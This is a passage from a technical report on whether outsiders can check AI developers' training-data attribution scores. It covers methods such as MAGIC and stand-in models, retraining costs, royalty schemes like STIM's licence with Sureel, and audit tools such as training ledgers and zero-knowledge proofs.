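Subtracting the sum of a group's scores from the outcome predicts what the outcome would be without those examples. With 1% of the data removed, Ilyas and Engstrom found a rank correlation between the predictions and the results of retraining of 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. The older methods did no better than chance on Gemma.

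Answering one question takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one A100 for the image classifier. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much space, so the original method saves only a few checkpoints and recomputes the rest. Quirke and colleagues reduced the recomputation by saving more checkpoints, roughly the square root of the number of training steps, or about 100 for a run of 10,000. They also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens. Removing the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the model's knowledge of biosecurity raised its loss on that subject 21 times as much as removing a random 10%.

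The doctor may have hundreds of questions, each of which needs its own backward pass. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce this cost by running the calculation on combinations of questions and estimating the individual answers:

| Backward passes for 500 questions | Image classifier | Small language model, fine-tuned on stories |
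|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

The figures are rank correlations with the results of retraining after removing 1% of the data. The method also needs an extra forward calculation for each backward pass. So far, it hasn't been possible to save most of the computation without losing most of the accuracy.

Contributors are better off because one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of questions. If the contract pays for average performance on a validation set, one pass gives every contributor's score, however many validation cases there are.

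MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its correlation for the image classifier was 0.78 with 5% removed. Removing a hospital that supplied a fifth of the records is well outside the range where the method works best. MAGIC also measures the effect of small changes to the full dataset, so, like leave-one-out, it assigns scores close to zero to two interchangeable records.

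Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights cause proportionate changes in the outcome, but many standard training procedures are not. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point, but the data from those steps then gets no score. An outsider who changes the procedure to make it smooth would be scoring a different model from the developer's.

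### Faster approximations for language models

Many methods that follow the training run assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update using past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected for this. They compared the scores with the results of repeating a run without a single example:

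| Model | Learning rate | Correlation, assuming plain gradient descent | Correlation, accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helps everywhere, but the scores are much better when training takes small steps. Errors also accumulate over the rest of the run, so the scores are least accurate for examples the model saw early. The calculation requires a record of the run, including the batches and learning rates.

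In September 2026 Liu and colleagues, who built the dattri-LLM software, reported that this method slightly outperformed MAGIC on GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.845 against 0.833, and took less time. They also ran it on OLMo-3-7B. These are probably the best results so far for a fast method on language models, but each training run had only 16 steps, using 512 sequences of 128 tokens in batches of 32. Since Deng and colleagues found that errors grow with the length of the run, the results cannot show how well the method would work over a full pretraining run.

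Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes doing the heavy computation once, for all later questions. In Gunn's example, an artist who suspects that a model's output derives from her work looks up her pictures in the training data and asks how likely the output would have been without them. Beforehand, the developer repeats the training about 1/ε² times, where ε is the acceptable error, each time tracking how the parameters would respond to a random combination of small changes in the data weights. Averaging the stored results then predicts the effect of removing any small group of training examples, including interactions within the group.

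For an error of 0.1, this means about 100 times the compute of training the model, plus storage for 100 models, before constants and logarithmic factors. Each answer takes about 100 times as long as running the model once, which an artist could afford to pay for. The proof assumes that higher-order effects of the data weights fade quickly, and Gunn has tested this assumption only on microgpt, a minimal language model. The artist would also need the stored results to ask her question independently, and these contain the model's parameters. If the developer keeps them private, she has to trust the developer's answers.

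### Small stand-in models

An outsider who cannot afford to train the developer's model could train a much smaller one on the same data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Alaa Khaddaj, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Mądry tested whether training data affects small and large models alike. They trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on each of ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by selection methods. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the training sets that gave the small models low loss did the same for the largest.

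Results from a 57-million-parameter model correlated strongly with those from a 760-million-parameter model, although the smaller model was trained with 175 times less compute. The smallest model used 370 times less compute, and its results still agreed well with the large model's on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. On some tasks, the small models' losses were informative even though their answers were no better than guessing.

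These results concern whole training sets. Wikipedia and a web crawl differ in so many ways that even a crude model may rank them correctly. Two hospitals with similar patients would be much harder to rank. Khaddaj and colleagues also tested scores for individual images, using TRAK. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, scores from the largest model had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the results of retraining that model, and scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller had at least 0.19. The smaller models lost little accuracy, but even the largest model's scores were not very accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues note that more accurate methods might depend more on model size.

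Later results are mixed. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 examples of harmful advice, which made them give harmful answers on other subjects too. For OLMo 3 7B, removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples lowered the rate of harmful answers from about 45% to 40%, while removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. Scores from one model also helped to filter the data for others in the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, but they worked best for the model that produced them. The most influential examples differed between model families and sizes.

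*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used scores from a 1-billion-parameter model to choose which examples to rewrite for three other models. The borrowed scores sometimes had a weaker effect than each model's own scores and sometimes a stronger one. Earlier evidence suggests that scores from models of very different sizes may not agree at all on some questions. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the most influential texts for an 810-million-parameter model mostly shared short phrases with the question, while those for a 52-billion-parameter model shared its theme. Outsiders who use a small model as a stand-in might therefore credit a writer whose wording resembles the output and overlook one whose ideas shaped it.

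### What an outsider can conclude from a mismatch

If a contributor pays for a stand-in model and its scores differ from the developer's, the developer may have cheated, but the difference may also have an innocent cause. The stand-in may be the wrong size or design, or randomness in training may have changed the scores. The two parties may also have used different methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods from four families on seven fine-tuned language models and found low agreement between families.

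Chen and colleagues prove that, for random subsets of a fixed size, the correlation between two sets of predictions equals the correlation between the two lists of scores. So if the developer's scores are perfect and the stand-in's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the developer's, the stand-in's scores also have a correlation of 0.3 with the true scores and explain 0.3², or 9%, of their variance. The remaining uncertainty about any one score is √0.91, or 95%, of the original spread, so the contributor has learned almost nothing about her own score. With a correlation of 0.98, the uncertainty falls to 20% of the original spread.

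If both parties use imperfect methods with unrelated errors, the expected correlation between their lists is the product of each list's correlation with the truth. Two honest parties whose lists each have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth would expect a correlation of only 0.25 with each other.

Good agreement between two lists of scores can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores from a copy of GPT-2 that had not been trained on the fine-tuning data. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. If two lists agree because both reflect general similarity between texts, their agreement is weak evidence of what happened in the developer's run.

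A contributor who supplied 10,000 examples can learn more, because random errors largely cancel in her total. Errors from using a stand-in model do not cancel if they affect all her examples in the same way. An auditor could estimate these errors by applying the developer's stated method to stand-ins of several sizes, with several random seeds. If the contributor's total is consistently high across the stand-ins but close to zero in the developer's list, the developer should have to explain why. Such a gap would justify an investigation but would not prove fraud, and a dishonest developer could avoid notice by keeping the scores within the normal range of disagreement.

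### Exact scores for nearest-neighbour models

Such disputes disappear if the contract specifies scores that anyone with the data can compute exactly. KNN-Shapley already gave exact scores for votes in which all neighbours count equally. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) extended this to models that predict a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, and give nearer records more weight.

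The scores were hard to compute because a weighted average divides by the total weight of the K nearest records, which changes from subset to subset. The best earlier exact method had to go through every possible set of neighbours, about 8 × 10²² sets for 100,000 records and K = 5. Lyu and Peng instead group the sets by total weight. The squared error of a set is R²/A², where A is its total weight and R is the weighted sum of its records' differences from the true value. In their example with four records, four pairs have A = 3, and their values of R are 0, 5, −4 and 1. Their squared errors add up to (0 + 25 + 16 + 1)/9, so the algorithm can store the sum 42 instead of the individual pairs.

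When weights are rounded to a fixed number of levels and the records are already sorted by distance, the running time grows in proportion to the number of records. For 100,000 synthetic records and K = 5, one validation case took 8.5 seconds, so 1,000 cases would take about 2.4 hours. Without rounding, the algorithm returns values with a certified error bound that always holds, whereas the usual bounds for random sampling hold only with high probability.

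Lyu and Peng also tested random sampling with the same computing time as their exact algorithm. With ten validation cases, the sampled ranking's agreement with the exact one (1 is perfect and 0 is none) fell from 0.93 for 150 records to 0.34 for 100,000. Many of the records in the top 10% also differed between two sampling runs. Two honest parties who rely on sampling could therefore have a dispute that exact values would prevent.

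As with ZK-Value, these scores describe a nearest-neighbour model, not the neural network a buyer may train. Recomputing them also requires everyone's records, so the regulator in the hospital example still cannot do it.

### Who can afford to recompute

For ordinary neural networks, outsiders can most realistically recompute scores when the developer publishes everything. The OLMo and Pythia language models come with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Open-1B goes further, since anyone can replay its training and get exactly the published parameters.

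The table estimates the cost of recomputing scores, assuming $3 per chip-hour. The MAGIC figures are for one question or one weighted sum of questions, and assume that training is smooth.

| Model and data | Method | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, CIFAR-10 | MAGIC | 0.25 | Under $1 |
| 67-million-parameter language model, 2.4 million sentences | MAGIC | 70–115 | $200–350 |
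| GPT-2 small, the Pile | Single-run Shapley | 100–200 | $300–600 |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | Compressed gradients (LoRIF) | Up to 400 | Up to $1,200 |
| Open-1B, 400 billion tokens | One round of gradients | 5,000–6,500 | $15,000–20,000 |
| Open-1B, exact replay | MAGIC | 100,000–170,000 | $300,000–500,000 |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 15 trillion tokens | One round of gradients | 4.4 million | $13 million |

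The gradient estimate for Open-1B is its actual training time divided by the slowdown from exactly repeatable arithmetic. The last row assumes that a chip performs 400 trillion operations per second.

A university group or an auditor can therefore afford accurate scores for small models, and approximate scores for the fine-tuning data of large ones. A well-funded auditor could also score the pretraining data of a model with one or two billion parameters, but only with less accurate methods. In the GPT-2 comparison by Quirke and colleagues, MAGIC's correlation was 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates MAGIC from a few checkpoints, reached 0.39, and TrackStar, which compresses gradients to handle very large datasets, reached 0.18. Even people who have the pretraining data of the leading models cannot recompute scores for it.

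Reducing the computation a method needs can also widen the gap between developers and outsiders. When scores required thousands of retrainings, the developer had to run them too. With single-run Shapley, the developer gets the scores with little extra computation during a training run it was going to do anyway. An outsider without access to that run has to repeat all of it, and unless training is exactly repeatable, the new scores belong to a slightly different model. If a company publishes neither its data nor its training procedure, outsiders can't run even an efficient method.

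An auditor with access to the developer's checkpoints could spot-check single-run scores, because each score is a sum over training steps. The auditor would load the parameters from a random step, recompute that step's contributions and compare them with the developer's records. If the developer had falsified 1% of the steps, checking 300 random steps would reveal it with 95% probability. In a run of 10,000 steps, those checks would take about 3% of the work of training. The developer would have to save the parameters and batches during training, and commit to them before it knew which steps the auditor would choose.

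## Relying on contracts, auditors and records of training

An auditor can spot-check a developer's scores only if she has access to its systems and the developer kept records during training. People who rely on her findings are like investors, who do not count a company's money themselves. The company has to keep books, an independent auditor inspects them, and the law punishes false statements. Some businesses already pay people based on attribution, but so far they have only parts of such a system.

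### Schemes that pay by attribution

STIM is a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters. In September 2025 it launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the 'world's first AI license for music'*. Songfox, a start-up in Stockholm, was the first company to take the licence. Another start-up, Sureel, calculates how much each song influenced the music a model generates.

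Under STIM's *License for AI services*, the AI company pays for training and again for the generated music. STIM divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence, which requires no attribution. It divides the money from generated music according to each work's influence or, if attribution does not give a reliable basis, according to how the AI service used the works in training. The company must use an approved attribution provider and, for now, send STIM the results every month. The results list which works influenced the output and by how much.

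The scores therefore go to the society. STIM's public description of the licence mentions no procedure for a songwriter to contest a score, though the contracts may contain one. A songwriter would also have trouble building a case, because Sureel's method is proprietary. The software learns "static attribution vectors" while the model trains, according to a patent cited in *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Developers have to build the software into the training run, so it cannot produce scores for music generators trained without it.

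At the launch, STIM said the arrangement "makes revenues auditable in real time". An audit of revenues can trace each payment back to a score, but the score may still be wrong. STIM calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and collects the monthly results partly to evaluate the technology. The pilot covers only rights holders whom STIM has consulted individually.

STIM also promised "neutral, third-party attribution technology". In June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*, Sureel will continue as a standalone platform for the whole industry, but one of the three largest music companies would own the firm that measures how much everyone's music contributed. Accounting firms may not normally own shares in the companies they audit, because people would doubt even honest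 reports.

Seven weeks later IMPEL and IMPF (2026), two organisations of independent music publishers, announced that their members would test Sureel's technology themselves on a selection of their works. IMPF's president said fair licensing requires "a vetted attribution engine". The publishers could check whether Sureel recognises works they know a model learned from. But the organisations will not make any works available for AI training. This seems to rule out the most direct test, which is to train one model with certain works and another without them.

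ProRata pays news publishers for a different kind of contribution, the use of their licensed articles in answers written by its answer engine, Gist. ProRata splits each answer into factual claims, matches them to the articles used, and credits each publisher for its share of the claims. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Prorata*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette, that the company keeps half of the advertising revenue and divides the rest in proportion to these shares. If an answer with ten claims earns 4 cents and one publisher supplied three of the claims, that publisher gets 0.6 cents.

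A publisher can check much of this by hand by reading the answer, finding the matching passages and counting the claims. No one has to retrain a model, since the scores cover only the articles used for that answer. Tobitt quotes ProRata's chief business officer, Annelies Jansen, as saying that the system has nothing to do with training data. The system therefore does not solve the problem of checking training data attribution.

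The publisher still needs ProRata's records to find out how many answers used its articles and what they earned. ProRata (2025) offered its partners data through an online portal. All partners have the same terms, and ProRata's own half of the revenue does not depend on how it divides the other half, so it has little reason to favour any partner. One possible exception is DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and is both an investor in ProRata and a participating publisher.

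Bria, which makes image generators, bases attribution on similarity. Bria's *Attribution Technology* describes software that compares each generated image with the training images on features such as composition, style and texture. Envato, a stock media marketplace, supplied some of the training images and intends to share the income with their authors, listed under "Other Royalties" on their monthly statements. An author who sees only that line cannot check the amount.

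Similarity can also differ greatly from influence. If a training set contains ten nearly identical photographs of a lighthouse, all ten will resemble a generated lighthouse, but removing any one might change nothing. The model might have learned how light falls on water from another photograph that looks nothing like the output.

| | STIM and Sureel | ProRata | Bria and Envato |
|---|---|---|---|
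| Who computes the scores | Sureel | ProRata | Bria |
| What the scores measure | Influence of training works on generated music | Share of an answer's claims found in each source | Similarity between generated and training images |
| Who receives the details | STIM | Publishers and readers | Authors see an amount on their statement |

### What an auditor with full access can check

A contract could give an auditor the training data, code and saved checkpoints so that she could recompute a sample of the scores. She would first have to establish that these records came from the real training run, because a developer who wanted to avoid paying a supplier could hand over a dataset without that supplier's files.

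In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a set of tests for this purpose, which they called proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript of the run, consisting of the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would be the obvious check, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. The auditor therefore runs cheaper tests:

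1. She repeats a few short stretches of training and compares the results with the next checkpoint.
2. She checks every checkpoint for signs that the model had just trained on the data listed for that stretch.
3. She confirms that the developer derived the starting parameters and the order of the data from the dataset itself, using a public formula. A developer who could choose these freely might construct a false dataset that appears to lead to the real model.

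The second test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues define memorization as

memorization of example d = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters, average memorization was highest at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on the data, and then faded. If the developer had invented a checkpoint, it would not show this peak.

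The same measurements give an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. The auditor calculates how much the memorization of each held-out example changed over a stretch of training, and finds the range that contains the lowest tenth of these changes. The model trained on neither the held-out examples nor any skipped ones, so about a tenth of the skipped examples should fall in that range too. If only 1% of the listed examples fall in it, the developer can have skipped at most about 10% of the listed examples (0.01/0.1).

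These tests can take as little as 1.3% of the compute of the original training run. If that proportion held for larger models, auditing Open-1B would take about 440 H100-hours, or $1,300 at $3 per hour. Auditing a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $170,000, which an auditor of a large company could afford.

Choi and colleagues do not claim that their tests would stop every attack, and they expect any efficient check to miss changes to a few data points. If a check can miss changes to up to 10% of the data, a developer could leave out a hospital that supplied 2% of the records without being caught. They also assume that the auditor will keep the data and the model secret. Even if the training transcript is accurate, the scores may be wrong, so the auditor still has to recompute some of them. For fine-tuning data, she may be able to recompute them all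 with a method like Li and colleagues'.

### Secure hardware

Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, an isolated area where even the machine's owner cannot easily read or change a program while it runs. When the program starts, the processor hashes its code and signs the digest with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the digest with that of the agreed program. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the signed record can cover the training data, the model and the scores.

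This would assure the regulator in the hospital example, much as ZK-Value does, that the agreed formula produced these scores from the committed records. The chip runs the ordinary program, so nobody has to turn the calculation into equations, and the method is not limited to formulas that are easy to prove. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer, its suppliers, and the chip's resistance to tampering.

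Only a few companies make such chips. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), consider this a serious weakness for international agreements, because a country may not trust another country's chipmaker. They estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install. Trusting the chipmaker is less of a concern for a songwriter in a dispute with a start-up, because the chipmaker has no stake in how the two divide their money.

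Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that secure hardware alone cannot establish which data a developer used. The chip can confirm that a program read a file with a certain digest, but not that the file contains everything the contributors supplied, or that the developer did not train another model elsewhere and offer that one to customers.

### Tying the scores to the model in use

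A developer could compute careful scores for one model and then sell access to another. STIM's contract addresses this by covering only one version of a model. If the AI company retrains the model or trains it further, STIM requires a new licence.

Signed statements can tie scores to a particular file. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that developers sign a list of facts about each training run, including the versions of the data and code, the settings and the type of chip. The statement also contains a hash of the finished model file, so anyone who has the file can hash it and check whether the statement refers to that model. An organisation would check the statement before using the model, then accept the model, block it or set it aside for inspection. This is a position paper with a plan for tests but no measurements yet.

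If the statement also contained the digest of the attribution scores, a developer could not later move the scores to another model. Contributors who compared digests would also notice if the developer had given them different lists. The statement could still be false, but the signature records who made it, which could help a contributor who takes a false claim to court.

The doctor who uses a model over the internet has no file to hash. The developer could run the model in secure hardware that signs the digest of the model it loaded, or produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gave the answer. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. That might be acceptable for a single disputed diagnosis, but not for every question doctors ask.

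### Training ledgers

A ledger records the training run step by step, in a form that makes later changes easy to detect. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, designed one for data sales. Before training, the developer commits to the list of documents and the starting parameters. After each step, it records which documents were in the batch, how well the model did on the validation set, and a digest of the new parameters. It then computes

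hₜ = hash(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Each hash depends on all the earlier entries. If someone altered entry 500 to remove a hospital's records from a batch, every hash from the 500th onwards would change, and an auditor who already had the last hash would notice.

A developer who published nothing until the end could still write the whole ledger afterwards, with hashes that fit together. To avoid this suspicion, it would have to publish hashes during training. Xu and colleagues suggest posting the commitments and the final hash on a blockchain but leave this for future work. The ledger's commitment also covers the documents' identifiers, so unless each identifier is a digest of the document's text, the developer could change the text without changing the ledger.

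Xu and colleagues state plainly that the ledger does not show that anyone carried out the training or the valuation correctly. Their own experiment shows how much this matters. They divided examples from three public datasets into small sources and valued each source with several methods, using a very simple stand-in model. They then compared each ranking with the change in performance when they left a source out:

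| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Leaving out one source at a time | 0.986 |
| Combined score with fixed weights | 0.483 |
| Number of examples | 0.203 |
| Shapley value, estimated by sampling | −0.042 |
| Influence functions | −0.932 |

The experiment used only 12 training examples from each dataset, which Xu and colleagues think may explain the poor result for influence functions. The 0.986 does not show that leaving out sources is accurate, because the reference came from the same calculation on the same stand-in. But the ledger would have protected any of these lists equally well. Under the influence scores, the sources that helped most by this measure would have received some of the smallest payments, and the auditor would have found no errors in the records.

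### Proofs that the training took place

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that each step in a ledger follows from the previous one. So far they work mainly for small models and for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. Akgül and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step took 17 to 31 seconds, and that anyone could check the final proof, a file of 4 to 6 megabytes, in under 200 milliseconds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that another system, VeriLoRA, handles models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes about 250 seconds per step on an A100. At these speeds, 1,000 steps would take about 5 to 9 hours to prove with the first system and almost three days with the second.

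Such a proof covers the data the developer committed to, but a contributor may suspect that the developer used her data without listing it. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a bank that believes a financial start-up trained a model on its customer records. Proving this would normally require the bank to disclose the records, which might break privacy law. In Sharma's protocol, the bank commits to its records before training and the start-up commits to its training data. An auditor can then verify the training and identify which training examples match the bank's records, without seeing either dataset.

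Sharma tested the protocol on credit-card data with simple regression models that had up to 23 inputs. Proving a step took about 3 seconds and produced 80 kilobytes of proof, and each comparison with the bank's records added 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes. The start-up commits to its data in two forms, one for each part of the protocol, but the protocol does not yet ensure that both contain the same data. The start-up could therefore train on the bank's records while presenting other records for comparison.

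Pretraining a leading model is far beyond these systems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. In June 2026 they proposed a way to reduce the extra cost to a few percent by proving only random samples of the work:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the dataset and the starting parameters.
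2. During training, the developer publishes digests of selected intermediate results from every layer at every step.
3. A device that the auditor controls records digests of the data passing between the developer's machines. This prevents the developer from inventing a run that never took place.
4. The auditor picks a step and a random selection of numbers from it. The developer repeats the step and proves in zero knowledge that these numbers follow from the committed design and data.

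Checking 4,605 numbers in a tested result will miss an error with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰ if 1% of the numbers are wrong, but 63% of the time if one in 10,000 is wrong. Leaving out a hospital's records should be easier to detect in the affected steps, because it would change much of the update to the model. But the auditor would have to test one of those steps, and if the affected steps made up only 1% of the run, finding one could take hundreds of random tests.

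Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would rise by 2–10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million training run. Most of the increase comes from making training exactly repeatable, which added 1.6–8.2% overhead for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The estimate applies to one common way of dividing a model among chips, and other ways would cost more until someone writes new software for them. Saving the parameters after every step would take 81 terabytes for 100 steps, so the developer would keep only the most recent ones and recompute older ones when needed.

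They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that the backward pass, the part of training that computes the gradients, was done correctly. They write that nobody has done this for a model with a million parameters or more. They presumably mean with the exact arithmetic that chips use, because VeriLoRA and similar systems cover larger models with simplified arithmetic. The first version would exclude reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word and include several of the largest open models.

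| Work | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | From 1.3% of training compute |
| Sharma | Regression with 23 inputs | 3 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | 250 seconds per step |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None yet; designed for 100 billion or more | Estimated at 2–10% of the training budget |

These four methods would give an auditor a reliable record of the data and the training. She could use it to compute attribution scores or test the developer's, but none of the methods checks scores by itself.

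### How far trust in an auditor can go

Contracts, signatures and hashes work for models of any size and need no new mathematics. They are also the only assurance that people now paid according to attribution scores have. An auditor can check things that no proof covers, such as whether the developer listed all its suppliers or whether a small supplier understood the formula it agreed to. A developer who signs a false statement can face penalties, which may deter cheating even if audits are rare.

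The main objection is that contributors who did not trust the developer must now trust an auditor, a chipmaker or an attribution company. This can still be an improvement if the new party has nothing to gain from how the money is divided and the contributors have a say in choosing it. STIM partly meets these conditions, since the AI company must use a provider that the society approves. Warner's purchase of Sureel shows that a provider can lose its independence after the contract is signed, so the contract should let the society replace a provider whose ownership changes.

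Auditing attribution scores also differs from auditing accounts because financial auditors can compare the books with something outside them, such as a bank statement or the goods in a warehouse. For an attribution score, the nearest equivalent is to retrain the model without some of the data, which is too expensive for large models. An auditor can therefore confirm that Sureel's software ran as agreed on the right songs and still not know whether its percentages are correct. As with a marketplace's formula, she could test the software by retraining small models and publish the results. The results might not fully apply to the large model, but they would give the songwriters some evidence of whether the scores are correct.

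## Whether a passing check protects a single contributor

When a developer's scores pass an auditor's retraining test, each contributor still wants to know whether her own score is right. The theorem of Karchmer and colleagues limits the error gap, a single number for the whole list, but they do not work out what that means for one person. The calculations below follow from the theorem but do not appear in their paper. They assume that outcomes lie between −1 and 1 and, unless noted, omit constant factors in the number of retrainings.

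### From the error gap to individual scores

Let cᵢ be the optimal score of contributor i, and let the claimed score be cᵢ + dᵢ, so that dᵢ is the amount by which the claimed score is wrong. By the Fourier expansion, interactions add the same amount to the error whatever scores the developer claims. When each point is in the training set half the time and the constant term is correct, the error gap is therefore

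gap = d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²

A gap of at most ε limits only the sum of the squared errors in the scores. If all the other scores are correct, one contributor's score can be wrong by as much as √ε, or about 0.22 for a tolerance of 0.05. The squares of the optimal scores add up to at most 1, so at most 20 contributors can have scores that large. The developer could set any one of the other contributors' scores to zero and stay within the tolerance.

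If each point is included with a probability p other than 0.5, and the constant is adjusted to match, each squared difference is multiplied by 4p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 this factor is 0.36, so the same tolerance allows almost three times as much squared change as at p = 0.5.

### An example with 50,000 contributors

Suppose 50,000 contributors each have an optimal score of 0.002. The squared scores add up to 0.2, which is the single-point weight B₁. Together these tiny scores matter a good deal, since the predicted outcome varies between random subsets with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

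| Change to the scores | Error gap |
|---|---|
| One contributor's score erased | 0.000004 |
| One client's score raised from 0.002 to 0.2 | 0.039 |
| 12,500 contributors' scores erased | 0.05 |
| All 50,000 scores halved | 0.05 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the theorem does not rule out any of these changes. If the developer divides $1 million in proportion to the scores, each contributor should get $20. Raising the client's score would give the client almost $2,000. Erasing 12,500 scores would move $250,000 from those contributors to the other 37,500. Halving every score would only just reach the tolerance, and it would not change anyone's share of the $1 million.

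A verifier with very precise estimates would be stricter than the theorem, because the protocol sets its pass mark only half the tolerance above the estimated residual. Even then, the developer could erase about 6,250 scores.

The guarantee is better for a contributor picked at random than for one a dishonest developer can choose to target. At a tolerance of 0.05, the typical (root-mean-square) error per score is at most 0.001, half the score each contributor deserves.

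If contributors are equal, a developer can erase the scores of up to a fraction ε/B₁ of them and still pass the check. Here that fraction is 0.05/0.2, or a quarter, regardless of the number of contributors. With a tolerance of 0.2, a list of all zeros would pass. The verifier already estimates B₁ when computing the residual, so it could set the tolerance to a small fraction of B₁. At 1% of B₁, the developer could erase at most 500 of the 50,000 scores, but the verifier would need about 250,000 retrainings.

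Lowering the tolerance enough to protect every contributor is impractical. Detecting one erased score would require a tolerance below 0.000004, and a check that strict would take more than 60 billion retrainings.

### When testing takes less work than recomputing

The verifier could estimate all the scores itself instead of testing the developer's. It would train n models on random subsets and estimate each cᵢ as the average of f(x)·xᵢ. The typical error of one estimate is at most 1/√n, so the squared errors of N scores add up to about N/n. Reducing this total to ε takes N/ε retrainings.

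In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) prove a bound of this form with an extra logarithmic factor. They study the Banzhaf value, a contributor's average effect when added to a random group of the others. This value is exactly twice her optimal score when each point is included half the time. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* gives a more conservative worst-case bound of N/ε² retrainings to learn all the scores, but fewer are enough if most scores are close to zero.

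With the developer's help, testing takes the verifier about 1/ε² retrainings. Dividing N/ε by 1/ε² gives Nε, so testing saves work only when N is larger than 1/ε.

| Contributors | Tolerance ε | Testing, with the developer's help | Recomputing all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 400 | 400 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |

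For a consortium of 20 hospitals, the natural unit is the hospital, whose records are either all in the training set or all out of it. At a tolerance of ε = 0.05, testing the scores takes as many retrainings as recomputing them, but recomputing also gives each hospital an estimate of its own score. Without the developer's help, a verifier needs about 1/ε³ retrainings, or 8,000, to test the scores, so it should recompute them instead.

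The difference matters for the small rural hospital if an operator moves 5% of the payout from it to a favoured client. Suppose all 20 hospitals deserve equal scores of 0.1, which again makes B₁ equal to 0.2. Then 5% of the payout is the rural hospital's entire share. Moving it changes two scores by 0.1 each, for a gap of 0.02, which the theorem allows at a tolerance of 0.05. If the verifier estimated the scores from 400 retrainings, each estimate would have a typical error of 0.05. The rural hospital's estimate would probably be around 0.1, and the discrepancy with its claimed score of zero would be a good reason to train more models.

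The verifier can estimate each hospital's score without training any extra models. In the spot-checking protocol, it already trains about 1/ε² models on fresh subsets to measure the prediction error. Each of those models either includes or excludes a given hospital, so together they give every hospital's score to within about ε. In this example that is 0.05, compared with the 0.22 that follows from the error gap. Karchmer and colleagues do not use the models this way, but it would be easy to add.

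Once the 8,000 models that the developer trained had passed the spot checks, the verifier could use them too, which would reduce the typical error to about 0.011. If 20 of these models were false, they could shift any one estimate by at most another 0.005. This would be useful protection for large contributors such as hospitals, but the estimates would still be much too rough for a contributor with a score of 0.002.

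### Estimating one small score

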